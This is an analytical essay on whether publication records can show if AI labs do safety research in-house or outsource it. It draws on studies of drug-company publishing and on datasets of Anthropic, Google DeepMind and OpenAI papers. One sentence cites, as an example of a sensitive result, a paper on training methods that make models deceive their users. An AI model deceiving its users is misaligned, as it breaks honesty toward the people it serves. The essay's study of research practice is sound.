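# Publication records as evidence of where AI companies' safety research is done

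## What a company's papers can reveal about its research

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publication records, including how many papers an organisation publishes, who signs them, where those people work and which fields the papers belong to. Science-policy researchers have long used it to study research inside companies, which outsiders otherwise see little of. Rafols, Hopkins and colleagues applied it to fifteen large drug firms in *Big Pharma, little science?* (2012) and argued that the firms were relying less on their own laboratories and more on other people's.

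Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do research to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, accident or unintended behaviour. Universities, nonprofits and contractors also do this safety research, some of them with a lab's money or special access to its models. If a lab publishes fewer safety papers of its own but is named more often on papers with outsiders, it may be moving the work to outside groups. It may also be doing as much as before and publishing less of it. The difference matters to anyone who has to judge how seriously a lab takes safety.

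A lab's accounts would be direct evidence of where its safety research is done. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook for compiling official research statistics, treats the performance of research and the sources of its funding as separate things to measure. Both figures for safety research would show how much a lab pays others to do. But labs keep most of their safety budgets and staffing private, and a headcount for "safety" depends on whom the company chooses to include. In their study of the drug industry, Rafols and colleagues could at least compare each firm's papers with its total spending on research and development (R&D) and its number of employees.

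Each research paper has a date, names, affiliations and a topic. The record goes back years, and anyone can count the papers without a company's permission. But a company's papers are public only because the company allowed their release, so any interpretation of the record has to start with why companies allow it.

### Why companies publish, and why they don't

When a company publishes its research, rivals can use the results without having paid for the work. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, and it raises the question of why companies publish at all.

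Hicks (1995) gives the classic answer in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge*. Much of what a research group knows is tacit know-how that its members never write down, and a paper signals that the group has it. Publishing also earns the group a technical reputation, which it needs because scientists exchange knowledge by barter, and a company with no standing among them has little to trade.

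*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies and sorts firms' motives for publishing into five groups. One is access to outside knowledge, the motive Hicks stressed. As a side effect, a paper can interest academics in a problem the company faces, and they may then work on it at their own expense, giving the company outside research it didn't commission.

Companies also publish to attract researchers, who like to publish for the reputation and for its own sake. Some will take lower pay at a company that lets them, so a company that forbids it may have to pay more. A paper in a good journal also improves a company's reputation with investors, because it is independent evidence that the company can do what it says. Publishing can serve a patent strategy, since nobody can patent what is already public. In 1994 the drug company Merck released data on human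 gene sequences, which kept others from taking out patents that could have blocked its later work on heart drugs. Papers also help sell drugs, because doctors trust a journal article more than a brochure, and published trials help a drug through approval.

It is unclear how well this list applies to AI. Most of the single-industry studies in the review cover research-heavy sectors such as pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and chemicals, and Rotolo and colleagues say that the literature offers too little evidence to judge how the strength of each motive varies between industries. Recruitment and reputation probably do motivate frontier labs to publish. The regulatory motive is more doubtful, because a lab can document a model's safety without publishing in a journal. Rotolo and colleagues also note that motives can differ between technologies within one company, so a lab might publish freely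 on one kind of safety problem and hardly at all on another.

The case for secrecy is that published research can help competitors. Rafols and colleagues point out that companies use secrecy and patents to protect the return on their research, and that the balance shifts as a drug moves through development. By the time a company runs clinical trials, it already holds the patent on the compound, so a paper about the trial gives rivals little they can use. A safety result at an AI lab may have no such protection. A paper on why a training method makes models deceive their users has to describe enough of the method to be useful to a competitor. Some safety results are also hazardous to publish, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. Commercial caution and real concern for safety can therefore both keep a paper unpublished, and the two look alike from outside. Whoever runs publication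 review, the internal process for approving, delaying, changing or blocking papers, has to weigh both.

### Why a company cannot hand over everything

A company needs its own researchers to make use of other people's research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. In-house research therefore produces new results and also helps the firm understand research done elsewhere.

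A company can buy that competence only up to a point, they argue, whether by hiring people, paying consultants or acquiring a smaller firm. Part of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself, including its routines, its particular problems and who knows what, and people learn this by working there. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field also risks what they call lockout. It no longer knows enough to see which new developments matter, so it sees no reason to start investing again, and the longer it waits, the more it costs to catch up.

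A lab that outsourced AI safety research, such as work on detecting deception in its models, would still need staff who could judge the findings and build them into training. Those staff would probably keep doing some research and publishing some of it. Outsourcing is therefore a poor explanation when a lab's own papers on a subject stop altogether. The lab has either given up the subject, which makes it less able to use anyone else's work on it, or continued the research without publishing it.

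### One equation, three unknowns

The link between research and papers fits in one line:

$$\text{published papers} = \text{research effort} \times \text{results per unit of effort} \times \text{propensity to publish}$$

Research effort is the staff time, money and computing power that go into research, whether or not any of it is published. Productivity is the number of results per unit of effort. Propensity to publish is the share of finished research that the organisation releases as public papers. If each result makes one paper, the number of public papers is, by definition, research effort multiplied by productivity and by propensity to publish.

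Suppose a lab puts 100 researcher-years into safety, finishes one result for every two researcher-years, and publishes 60% of its results. That makes 30 papers. The count falls to 15 if the lab halves its staff, if harder problems halve what the same staff can finish, or if managers start releasing 30% of results instead of 60%. Only the staff cut is a retreat from research, but a reader can't tell it from the other two by counting papers. A steady count is also ambiguous, because a lab that doubled its staff and halved the share of results it published would still put out 30 papers.

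Economists who study patents have struggled for decades to separate how productive research is from how often its results are patented. de Rassenfosse (2010), in *Productivity and Propensity*, writes the number of patents as $P = \delta\lambda R$, where $R$ is research effort, $\lambda$ is the rate at which effort yields inventions, and $\delta$, the propensity to patent, is the share of inventions that their owners patent. Even with $P$ and $R$ known, infinitely many pairs of $\delta$ and $\lambda$ fit the data. To separate the two, he compares the same industry in different countries and makes two assumptions. He assumes that the distribution of inventions by value is the same everywhere, and that inventors everywhere patent inventions above some threshold of value at about the same rate. If so, the number of high-value patents per unit of effort shows which country's research is more productive,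 and propensity accounts for the rest of the difference in patent counts.

De Rassenfosse's method probably doesn't work for safety papers. Owners have good reason to patent their most valuable inventions because a patent protects them, but a paper gives the result away, so a lab may be least willing to publish its most valuable findings. There may therefore be no threshold of value above which all labs behave alike. De Rassenfosse also built the method for whole industries and considers it less suited to single firms, which may have too few patents or differ too much in their patenting habits. He could also look up $R$, whereas for safety research at a frontier lab all three terms on the right-hand side are unknown. We can't work out any of them from the paper count without outside evidence on at least two.

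Rafols and colleagues acknowledge that publications do not in themselves reflect what is happening to drug research. They write that a large body of papers can raise questions to check against other data, such as patents and drug projects. They had about 10,000 papers a year to work with. A single lab publishes far fewer safety papers, so the departure of one productive team could change the trend.

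### What the three measures are meant to show

Paper counts are meant to track how much research a company does, but they depend on how one credits shared work. Full counting credits a company with one paper for every paper on which it has an author, while fractional counting credits it with a fraction equal to its share of the authors. A paper with two authors from a lab and eight from universities adds 1 to the lab's total under full counting and 0.2 under fractional counting. The choice matters most when author teams are growing, because a full count can hold steady while the company's part in the work shrinks.

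Co-authorship is meant to show how far a company depends on outside researchers. Analysts count joint papers, which have at least one author from the company and at least one from outside. Lead authorship, meaning first or corresponding author, is a rough sign of who directed the work. Katz and Martin warn in *What is Research Collaboration?* that co-authorship is only a partial indicator of collaboration. In the drug industry, author lists can also be deliberately misleading. Rafols and colleagues mention ghostwriting, in which research by company scientists appears under the names of academics.

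A deeper problem with this measure is that it has two reasonable but opposite readings. Rafols and colleagues take a growing share of outside collaboration as a hint of outsourcing. Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, used joint papers with publicly funded scientists to measure how well connected a drug firm was to the wider scientific community. They argue that firms gain access to academic science by doing basic research in-house and rewarding staff who publish. On this reading, a lab with many joint papers might simply have a strong research group that outsiders want to work with. Checking whether the lab's purely internal papers are falling at the same time helps to choose between the readings. But internal papers could also fall while joint papers hold up because the lab has become less inclined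 to publish, if outside co-authors insist on publishing and internal teams have nobody to do so.

A change in the subjects a company publishes on is taken as a sign of where its research effort is going. Its researchers may have moved to the new subject and left the old one to someone else. But here too, the company may only have changed its mind about what it can safely disclose.

All three measures should be compared with the same figures for comparable papers from everyone else. If author teams are getting larger across a whole field, a lab will publish more joint papers even if it never decided to collaborate more.

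### Outsourcing and its look-alikes

Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), in *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition*, define R&D outsourcing as a contract under which an outside organisation performs a research task for a client, for payment and for a limited time, and hands over the results with the rights to exploit them. They distinguish it from offshoring, where a company moves research to another place but could still carry it out itself. Their definition is a little narrow for AI, because a lab can provide access to an unreleased model or computing time instead of money, and can steer a project without owning the results. For AI, it is better to define outsourcing as a company using its money, models or direction to have outside organisations do research it would otherwise do itself. The last condition is the most important and the hardest to check, since nobody can observe the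 research a lab would have done.

Ordinary collaboration fails that test because each group brings something the other lacks, both shape the question, and the company's own effort may well increase. Recruitment fails it too, although it can produce the same publication record. When a professor joins a lab and keeps a university post, or a doctoral student spends a summer there, the resulting paper lists a university beside the company, as a joint publication would, even though the lab has brought the researcher in.

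Independent oversight is the case most easily confused with outsourcing, because an outside evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities needs access to the lab's model and may take the lab's money, just as a contractor would. The lab could run the same tests with its own staff, but they wouldn't be independent, which is the reason for asking an outsider. The difference between an evaluator and a contractor depends on who chose the questions and who decides what becomes public. If the lab controls both, the evaluator is in practice a contractor, even if the lab publicly describes the work as independent.

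Author lists show little of the outside research a company supports. Contract research may have no company author, and so be missing from both the paper count and the count of joint papers. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, a study of drug-company research priorities, partly addresses this by keeping two sets of papers for each industry question: those with a company author and those that acknowledge company funding. Acknowledgements can reveal paid work that affiliations don't, but they depend on authors declaring the support, and a lab's help with models or computing time may be harder to recognise in them than a grant.

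## How the method was used on drug companies

By the 2000s many observers believed that drug research was in crisis. Companies were spending more every year, yet regulators approved no more new drugs than before. The large firms responded by merging, closing laboratories and buying more research from outside. Rafols and colleagues examined whether the firms' publications reflected these changes. They chose eight European firms and seven American ones, including Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Novartis, and searched the Web of Science, a large index of scientific journals, for papers their staff published from 1995 to 2009. The search covered articles, reviews, letters, notes and conference papers, and returned 160,841 records.

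### Fewer papers, once mergers are allowed for

The fifteen firms' yearly output of papers fell by about 9% over the period. In the 350 journals where the firms published most, total papers rose by 16%, so the firms' share fell from 5% to 4%. Meanwhile, large drug companies were raising their R&D budgets by between 50% and 400% a decade. The firms' own contribution probably fell by more than 9%, because Rafols and colleagues used full counting and the firms' papers were gaining outside co-authors.

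The 9% also depends on how the study handles mergers. Rafols and colleagues listed each firm's subsidiaries and acquisitions, and counted an acquired company's papers from both before and after the purchase. Without that rule, a firm could double its counted output by buying a rival. When they counted only papers under the name of the main firm or the firms that merged to form it, output rose by 8%.

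A made-up case shows how both results can be true. A company that publishes 500 papers a year buys one that publishes 300, closes half of its new laboratories and puts its own name on the rest. Their combined output falls from 800 papers to 650, but the number under the buyer's name rises from 500 to 650. Pfizer did close the former laboratories of Searle, Upjohn and Warner-Lambert some time after acquiring them. GlaxoSmithKline's combined output dropped sharply after Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham merged to form it in 2000. Johnson & Johnson was the only one of the fifteen companies whose output grew significantly.

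The combined count is the better guide to whether research disappeared, but it includes papers that companies published before the drug firms bought them. If a drug firm bought a small biotechnology company in 2008, the firm's total for 1995 includes the small company's papers from that year, when the two may have had no connection. The 9% fall is therefore for a fixed group of laboratories, some of which joined the fifteen firms only late in the period.

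### Joint papers and who led them

The co-authorship figures start in 1998 because the index lacks some data on first and corresponding authors for earlier years. The table gives the main results from Rafols and colleagues.

| | 1998 | 2002 | 2006 | 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms' papers with an outside partner | 62.1% | 67.6% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Baseline collaboration rate (estimate) | 55.0% | 59.0% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
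| Joint papers with a company first author | 43.1% | 38.4% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Joint papers with a company corresponding author | 40.7% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| The same, in fields where the firms' output grew | 43.9% | 38.9% | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| The same, in fields where it shrank | 52.3% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 48.8% |

Rafols and colleagues took the rise in joint papers, from 62.1% to 71.7%, as a sign that the firms were outsourcing. Their own baseline gives that reading little support. It comes from random samples of 2,000 papers a year in the 200 journals where the firms published most, and there the collaboration rate rose by 11.4 percentage points, against 9.6 for the firms. The firms did start higher and so had less room to rise. But the share of papers with no outside partner fell from 37.9% to 28.3% at the firms and from 45.0% to 33.6% in the baseline, and both of those are falls of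 a quarter. The firms collaborated more than their field throughout, and the whole field was moving the same way at about the same speed. (The baseline is a little rough. The samples cover 1995, 1999, 2004 and 2009, so its figures for the first three years in the table are presumably interpolated.)

Rafols and colleagues nevertheless report that co-authorship grew faster at the firms than in the baseline. Their measure is the average number of authors and of organisations per paper, which can grow without any change in the collaboration rate. A paper with twenty organisations instead of two still counts as one joint paper, but it raises the average much more. Very large collaborations, with more than twenty organisations and more than forty authors, at least doubled over the period. Clinical trials that recruit patients at many hospitals tend to produce such papers, so the growth in team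 size may be due more to trials than to contracted laboratory work.

Lead authorship is better evidence. The share of joint papers with a company first author fell from 43.1% to 35.0%, and the share with a company corresponding author fell from 40.7% to 33.6%. Rafols and colleagues conclude that outside partners were increasingly taking the intellectual lead. A general trend toward collaboration doesn't explain this so easily, since every paper has a lead author, and that person was less and less often from the company.

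Part of the fall in drug companies' share of lead authorships could still be due to the rising number of organisations per paper. If the first author were equally likely to come from any organisation on a paper, a firm would lead half of its papers with one partner and a third of its papers with two. An increase from about 2.3 organisations per joint paper to about 2.9 would then be enough to lower a firm's share from 43% to 35%. Rafols and colleagues give no baseline for lead authorship, so a university department that published in the same journals may have seen its share fall just as much.

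The firms' purely internal papers fell from 37.9% to 28.3% of a shrinking total, so their number must have dropped by more than a quarter, while the number of joint papers changed much less. Outsourcing would produce that pattern, but so would a growing reluctance to publish.

### From chemistry towards the clinic

Biomedical science and chemistry remained the firms' largest subjects, but they published fewer papers in both. Their output grew in computational biology, health services research and clinical medicine, including oncology and rheumatology. In research on the brain, the firms moved from basic neuroscience towards psychiatry and clinical neurology. Rafols and colleagues describe the change as a shift from research to development, though they admit this is crude.

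Rafols and colleagues compared some of these trends with counts of drug projects. Oncology and rheumatology were growing on both measures. In cardiovascular disease, papers rose by 2.5% over ten years while the number of projects fell by 5%, and they treat this mismatch as a warning against hasty interpretation. Papers on plants and the environment declined, possibly because Novartis and Zeneca spun out their agrochemical divisions in 2000 and merged them into a new company, Syngenta, whose papers no longer counted as theirs.

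The firms' loss of lead authorship was concentrated in fields where they were publishing more. The share of papers with a company corresponding author fell from 43.9% to 35.6% in those fields, and from 52.3% to 48.8% in fields where they were publishing less. Both sets of figures are above the overall rate, partly because a journal can belong to several fields, so the trends are more reliable than the levels. The contrast is weaker when Rafols and colleagues sort papers by journal. The share fell from 52.4% to 46.6% in journals where the firms were publishing more and from 50.9% to 48.8% in journals where they were publishing less.

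Their explanation is that a firm builds up expertise slowly, keeping its competence in the subjects it has always worked on and entering new ones as the junior partner. That is plausible for computational biology, where a drug firm of the 1990s had a lot to learn. In clinical medicine, though, a company may prefer to list an academic as first author of a trial report even when its own staff directed the trial, because doctors and investors see academics as disinterested and trust their findings more.

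### Why outsourcing was believable

Rafols and colleagues supported their case with industry reports as well as papers. The reports described a series of laboratory closures, and by one estimate the drug industry had lost 300,000 jobs since 2000. The fall in European output was concentrated in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and France. Pfizer closed its British research site at Sandwich after the period of the study.

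The firms' papers from outside Europe and the United States rose only from about 500 to about 650 a year, and most of those came from rich countries such as Japan and Canada, so the firms had not simply moved their laboratories to Asia. Outside partners in China, Brazil and South Korea became more common, but Rafols and colleagues think this was most likely because companies were running more clinical trials there, often through contract research organisations, which run trials for a fee.

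Some companies said they were looking for new drugs outside their own laboratories. Sanofi-Aventis, whose output fell from about 1,200 papers a year to about 400, reported that 64% of the projects in its development portfolio in February 2011 had originated in external research. AstraZeneca set a target of 40% by 2014. In 2008, GlaxoSmithKline's chief executive advised large drug companies to choose a scientific idea to bet on, compare the outside groups working on it, and sign a contract with the best. Other research on where drugs come from also showed a large role for outsiders. Munos found that large firms' share of drugs approved in the United States had fallen from about 80% in 1980 to about 50% in 2008. Kneller traced at least half of the new drugs discovered there between 1998 and 2007 to public laboratories or small firms.

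Some of this evidence supports the conclusion less well than the rest. Rafols and colleagues assume that the firms with the fewest papers for their R&D spending outsource the most, but their own figures show that many other things must affect that ratio. Merck and Johnson & Johnson each spent about £4.5 billion a year on R&D in the mid-2000s, but over the fifteen years Merck published 21,697 papers and Johnson & Johnson 7,197. Johnson & Johnson had the lowest ratio of the fifteen firms, yet it was the one whose output was growing. Rafols and colleagues also note that the number of new alliances between drug and biotechnology firms halved, and take this as a sign that in-house research was declining, but on the face of it fewer alliances should mean less outsourcing.

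More recent figures on the origins of drugs mostly continue the trend. According to *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022*, small and medium-sized companies created 49% of the first-in-class drugs approved in the United States from 2011 to 2014 and 62% of those approved from 2019 to 2022. A first-in-class drug works by a mechanism that no earlier drug used. *Comparative analysis of FDA approvals by top 20 pharma companies (2014–2023)* puts the twenty largest firms' share of the industry's R&D output at 72% in 2014 and 40% in 2023. The University of St. Gallen's press release about the same research, *the throne of big pharma is shaking*, gives a much steeper fall in their share of new approvals, from 90% to 35%. The two presumably count different things, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but both show one.

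Established drug companies may have kept a larger role in medicines generally than in the most novel ones. *Provenance and Clinical Benefit of Medicines Introduced to the French Market* traced the origins of 632 medicines, including less novel ones, introduced between 2008 and 2018. The pharmaceutical industry had originated 55.4% of the 632, academic institutions 17.7% and biotechnology companies 16.0%. Most of the rest came from joint work.

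A drug's external origin also doesn't necessarily mean that the company outsourced research. A figure like Sanofi's 64% includes drugs from experiments that a company paid a university to run, which is outsourcing, but also promising compounds that it bought from start-ups years after other investors paid for the discovery. In the second case, the company acquired the result of research it neither funded nor directed.

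### Other counts, other answers

*The landscape of scientific publication activity by Big Pharma*, a later study from Leiden University's Centre for Science and Technology Studies (CWTS), covers more firms, tracking 23 large drug companies from 1995 to 2016. Their output fell from more than 12,500 papers in 1995 to around 11,500 by 2001 and then stayed at roughly that level, so after 2001 the firms declined only relative to other health research. Health research grew by 125% worldwide over the full period, and the firms lost more than half of their share of it. Measured against the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany together, where health research grew by 70%, they lost a little under half. Rafols and colleagues found a smaller fall, from 5% to 4%, partly because their period was shorter and partly because their baseline was a fixed list of journals in which drug firms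 already published heavily.

Between 1995 and 2015 the 23 firms doubled their output of papers on clinical trials, about as fast as everyone else, even though their total output dipped. Their other papers must therefore have fallen by more than the total did. CWTS suggests that the companies were outsourcing drug discovery and early laboratory research while staying directly involved in trials. That fits the earlier shift towards clinical fields, but companies also have less freedom to keep trials private, because regulators, doctors and health insurers press them for the results. Some of the gap between trial and discovery papers may therefore come from differences in what firms could keep private.

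The Leiden series also shows that mergers don't always end in closures. Output fell steeply after Pfizer bought Wyeth and after Merck bought Schering-Plough, but rose after the merger that created AstraZeneca and after Roche took over Genentech.

*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found a larger retreat from publishing among American companies in general, with drug firms as an exception. The study matched 452,297 papers published between 1980 and 2006 to more than 4,000 listed companies that did R&D and held at least one patent. The average number of papers per publishing firm fell by about 60%. Much of the fall came from newer companies that published little, but individual firms also published about 20% less each decade. In the drug industry, papers per firm rose by roughly 23% a decade, although papers in the most influential journals declined,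 as they did in every industry.

An earlier version of this research ranked drug companies among the steepest decliners. In *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi divided each firm's papers, weighted by citations, by its accumulated R&D spending. That ratio fell in every technology area, and faster in pharmaceuticals than in chemicals or biotechnology. If a drug firm publishes a fifth more papers while its accumulated spending doubles, its ratio falls even though its paper count rises. The choice of measure therefore probably accounts for much of the reversal, though the two versions also differ in their samples and in how they sort firms into industries.

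Arora, Belenzon and colleagues returned to the subject in *Companies persist with biomedical papers* (2019), using data up to 2015. They found that the number of papers per firm in the life sciences fell until 2000, then recovered to slightly below its 1980 level. They suggest that the recovery came from a sharp increase in American public funding for biomedical research, partly because publicly funded projects often require results to be made public. If they are right, the number of papers rose partly because firms published a larger share of their research, which can't be seen from the paper count alone.

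These results don't necessarily contradict Rafols and colleagues. The American samples include many smaller biotechnology firms, the kind that large drug companies were supposedly handing their research to. If research did move from large firms to small ones, the large firms' output could shrink while the industry's total did not.

### Less research, or less publishing?

After presenting their evidence for outsourcing, Rafols and colleagues concede that the firms might be doing at least as much research as before but publishing less of it. They take this point from Tijssen's *Is the commercialisation of scientific research affecting the production of public knowledge?* (2004), which found an earlier decline in papers from corporate laboratories, between 1996 and 2001. Academic partners might not mention a company's involvement, or the company might fear that a paper would reveal an idea before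 it could file a patent. Scandals over ghostwritten articles had also made journals more suspicious of papers from drug companies. A firm may even become more open with its collaborators while publishing less, because it can share results with them privately.

Rafols and colleagues still think in-house research was shrinking, and they base this on the closures and the industry reports. They add that under either explanation the firms were withdrawing from open science. That is true, but it is a weaker conclusion than their abstract's "gradual decrease in internal research efforts", which counts of papers alone could not have established.

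Arora and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with data from across American industry. They first examined which kinds of papers had declined. They argue that if companies had become more secretive, applied work should have been held back first, because it is the most useful to a competitor. The decline was concentrated in highly cited papers and influential journals, where they assume most of the work is basic. In the 2015 version, they tested this more directly, using journals graded by how basic their research is, and again found that basic papers had declined. The weak point is the assumption that applied work is the most sensitive. A firm can often patent an applied result and then publish it safely, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, whereas basic findings are harder to protect.

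The second test uses the prices of 26,884 company acquisitions. A buyer that had stopped publishing but still valued science should still pay extra for a target with good scientists. In the earlier deals, a target with 10% more publications (weighted by citations and age) sold for about 1.7% more. In the later deals that premium was gone, although buyers paid as much for patents as before. This test is more ingenious because it depends on what companies were willing to pay for, not what they chose to disclose. But only 836 of the targets had published anything, and if small firms had also become more secretive, their papers would have become a poorer guide to how good their scientists were.

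Arora and colleagues also cite official American statistics, in which research, as opposed to development, fell from 28% of corporate R&D in 1985 to 21% in 2009. They conclude that less publishing is unlikely to be the full explanation, though they can't rule it out.

Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues (2018), in *Vanishing industries and the rising monopoly of universities in published research*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar trends. They used fractional counting on some 28 million papers from 1980 to 2014 and found that American industry's output had fallen from more than 15,500 papers a year in the early 1990s to fewer than 9,900. The share of industry papers written with universities rose from 21% to 76% worldwide. But OECD figures showed no matching fall in American companies' spending on basic research, and industry's share of patents had grown. They infer that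 companies were still doing the research but had stopped sharing it with other scientists.

Their 76% should be read with care, because they identified companies by keywords in authors' addresses, so a hospital with "Inc" in its name counted as industry. Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano (2018) studied the 2,500 companies with the largest R&D budgets and found that 58% of the companies' papers from 2011 to 2015 had academic co-authors. That is still a majority, but the gap shows how much the rate depends on which organizations count as companies.

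Patent counts are also a doubtful measure of how much research a company is still doing. In 1989 IBM changed its reward system so that scientists had to earn between a quarter and half of their points through patents. According to Arora and colleagues, its yearly patents rose from 853 in 1992 to 3,626 in 2006, while its papers fell from 1,212 to 602. IBM was also steering its research towards commercial work at the time, so its patent count reflects both the new incentives and the new priorities.

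The spending figures are the stronger part of Larivière and colleagues' case. They conflict less with Arora and colleagues' figures than the two conclusions suggest, because research spending can grow while its share of a company's R&D budget shrinks, if development spending grows faster. Arora and colleagues themselves report that business research spending in the United States kept growing slowly after inflation. If companies spent slightly more on research but published fewer papers, the explanation is that each paper became more expensive to produce or that companies released less of what they found, rather than a decline in research effort.

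## Deciding which papers belong to a lab and count as safety

The drug studies took their papers from indexes of scientific journals, so editors had already decided what counted as a paper. Frontier labs publish much of their research outside journals. Some of it appears as preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of journal publication, and some appears only as blog posts or long web pages on the company's own site. Anyone counting a lab's safety papers has to decide where to look, which papers belong to the company, and which of those are about safety. Each decision can greatly change the total, and some can also change the trend.

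Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to show funders what the companies were already working on. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six American universities. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, asked what share of three labs' published research was about safety. The three studies built their datasets quite differently.

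| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same, plus Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 | To 2025, starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2021 for Anthropic and 2023 for Google DeepMind |
| Where they looked | Company websites and arXiv, the main preprint server for AI | OpenAlex, a large open index of research, plus Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites | Company websites |
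| What ties a paper to a company | The first author's affiliation, or a place on the company's website | The share of authors from the company | A place on the company's website |
| Who or what judged safety | People reading titles and abstracts | Keywords, then a language model reading titles and abstracts | A language model reading titles |
| Size | 80 safety papers | 383 company safety papers, or 255 under fractional counting | 378 items on all subjects |

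### Finding the papers

The easiest approach is to search an index for everything by a company's staff. When Strauss and colleagues tried this with OpenAlex, they found no papers from Anthropic, partly because OpenAlex leaves out research that appears only on company websites. But it does include most arXiv preprints, and Anthropic has posted well-known papers there, so OpenAlex had probably indexed some of them without linking them to the company. It links papers to organisations through a public registry. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns that papers can't be matched to an organisation that has no registry entry, or whose entry gives too little information about how its name appears on papers.

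Other indexes have similar gaps. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, built a dataset of company research that includes a count of AI safety papers for each firm. ETO's *Anthropic* page lists only nine AI research articles by company researchers between 2014 and 2024, while Delaney and colleagues found twelve Anthropic papers on just one subject, the inner workings of models, in a much shorter period. The dataset also can't be used to track future research, because ETO last updated it in October 2025 and archived it in May 2026, according to its *Documentation*.

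Strauss and colleagues filled the gap by collecting research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and adding what Delaney and colleagues had already gathered for those two companies. This was sensible, but it meant treating the companies differently. They counted all research on these websites, including research blog posts, as research on generative AI. They left out product promotions, posts that only repeated a paper, and system cards (companies' reports on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests). A paper from Google, Microsoft or Meta counted only if it was in OpenAlex and had a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in its title or abstract. They didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they say their sample probably understates the companies' influence as a result.

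The keyword filter could also create a false trend. Suppose a team at Google published ten safety papers every year, at first mostly on game-playing agents and later mostly on language models. Most of the early papers would fail the filter and most of the later ones would pass, so the team's output would seem to grow. The same shift at OpenAI would not affect its count, because research on OpenAI's website counted regardless of subject.

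"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) had about 13,000 citations, and all of its authors were from OpenAI, but Strauss and colleagues noticed that it seemed to be missing from their data. The data instead included an earlier version with a different title and no citations. This doesn't affect a count of papers, since one version replaces the other. But they removed duplicates by comparing titles, so if both versions had been present, the same research would probably have counted twice. When they found duplicates, they generally kept the peer-reviewed version, which can place a paper in a later year than the lab first released it.

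Counts based on company websites can miss research. Finke took 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Anthropic also publishes alignment research (work on getting models to behave as intended) on a separate website, and some of it is not on the main research page. Finke left that site out, so the count understates Anthropic's safety output. If Anthropic had been moving safety posts to the separate site over the years, the count would show a decline even if its researchers were publishing just as much.

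The items aren't equivalent either. As Finke points out, it is easier for a paper to get into an index than onto a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to be choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. Companies also use their front pages for what they most want people to see. A company might fill its blog with posts about new products, which would lower safety's share of the posts even if its safety teams published as much as before.

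Delaney and colleagues searched the three companies' websites by hand, then ran a program over arXiv to find papers with safety-related terms in their titles and a first author from one of the companies. Using both sources made them less likely to miss a paper, but they could still miss one if the company's website didn't link to it and its title contained none of the search terms. A plausible example is a Google DeepMind paper from July 2024, "Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders". Its title doesn't mention safety, but many safety researchers use sparse autoencoders to find recognisable concepts inside a model.

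### Working out who the authors work for

An index can include a paper without recording where its authors work, and arXiv's own records often lack affiliations. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) faced this problem when they studied whether universities and companies were writing more AI papers together. They collected papers from arXiv's AI section for 2021 to 2025 and looked up the authors' affiliations in OpenAlex, or in the web version of the paper if OpenAlex didn't have them. A language model then sorted the papers into academic, industry and mixed, using the authors' email addresses when the affiliations weren't enough. Of the 44,832 papers from 2025, 16,462 (37%) were still unknown.

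They read a random 50 of the unknown papers from each year and randomly assigned the rest in the same proportions. The growth rates from 2024 to 2025 changed considerably.

| Growth from 2024 to 2025 | Known papers only | With unknowns reassigned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic only | 22% | 33% |
| Industry only | 36% | 20% |
| Mixed | 16% | 48% |

After the correction, mixed papers went from the slowest-growing group to the fastest, so it is hard to accept Maganur and Kejriwal's description of the growth patterns as robust to the correction. The correction also depends on very few papers. Of the 50 unknown papers sampled for 2024, 10 were mixed, compared with 15 in the 2025 sample. A difference of five papers in samples that small could easily be chance. If the 2025 sample had also contained 10 mixed papers, the group would have grown by about 28% instead of 48%.

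The study covers the whole field, but a count for one lab has the same weakness, and it is harder to see. A search by company never returns a paper with no recorded affiliation, so a lab's missing papers don't appear even as unknowns. These papers may also differ from the rest. In the samples that Maganur and Kejriwal read, a larger share of the unknowns were mixed in 2025 than in any earlier year, and they suggest that complicated author lists are harder to resolve automatically. If so, joint papers are the most likely to go missing, and those are the papers needed to study outsourcing.

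This problem may be getting easier to solve. The COMET team trained a language model to extract affiliations from preprints and released the results for all of arXiv up to December 2025. The results won't help with research that labs publish only on their own websites.

The index can also change during a study. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, from Göttingen's university library (SUB Göttingen), describes records that lost their affiliations after OpenAlex released a rebuilt version in November 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, a repair had restored the links to institutions for about 20 million works, according to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). A researcher who ran the same search before the rebuild, just after it and again after the repair could get three different totals for the same lab and years. Drawing a whole series from one saved copy of the index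 is therefore safer than adding each new year as it comes.

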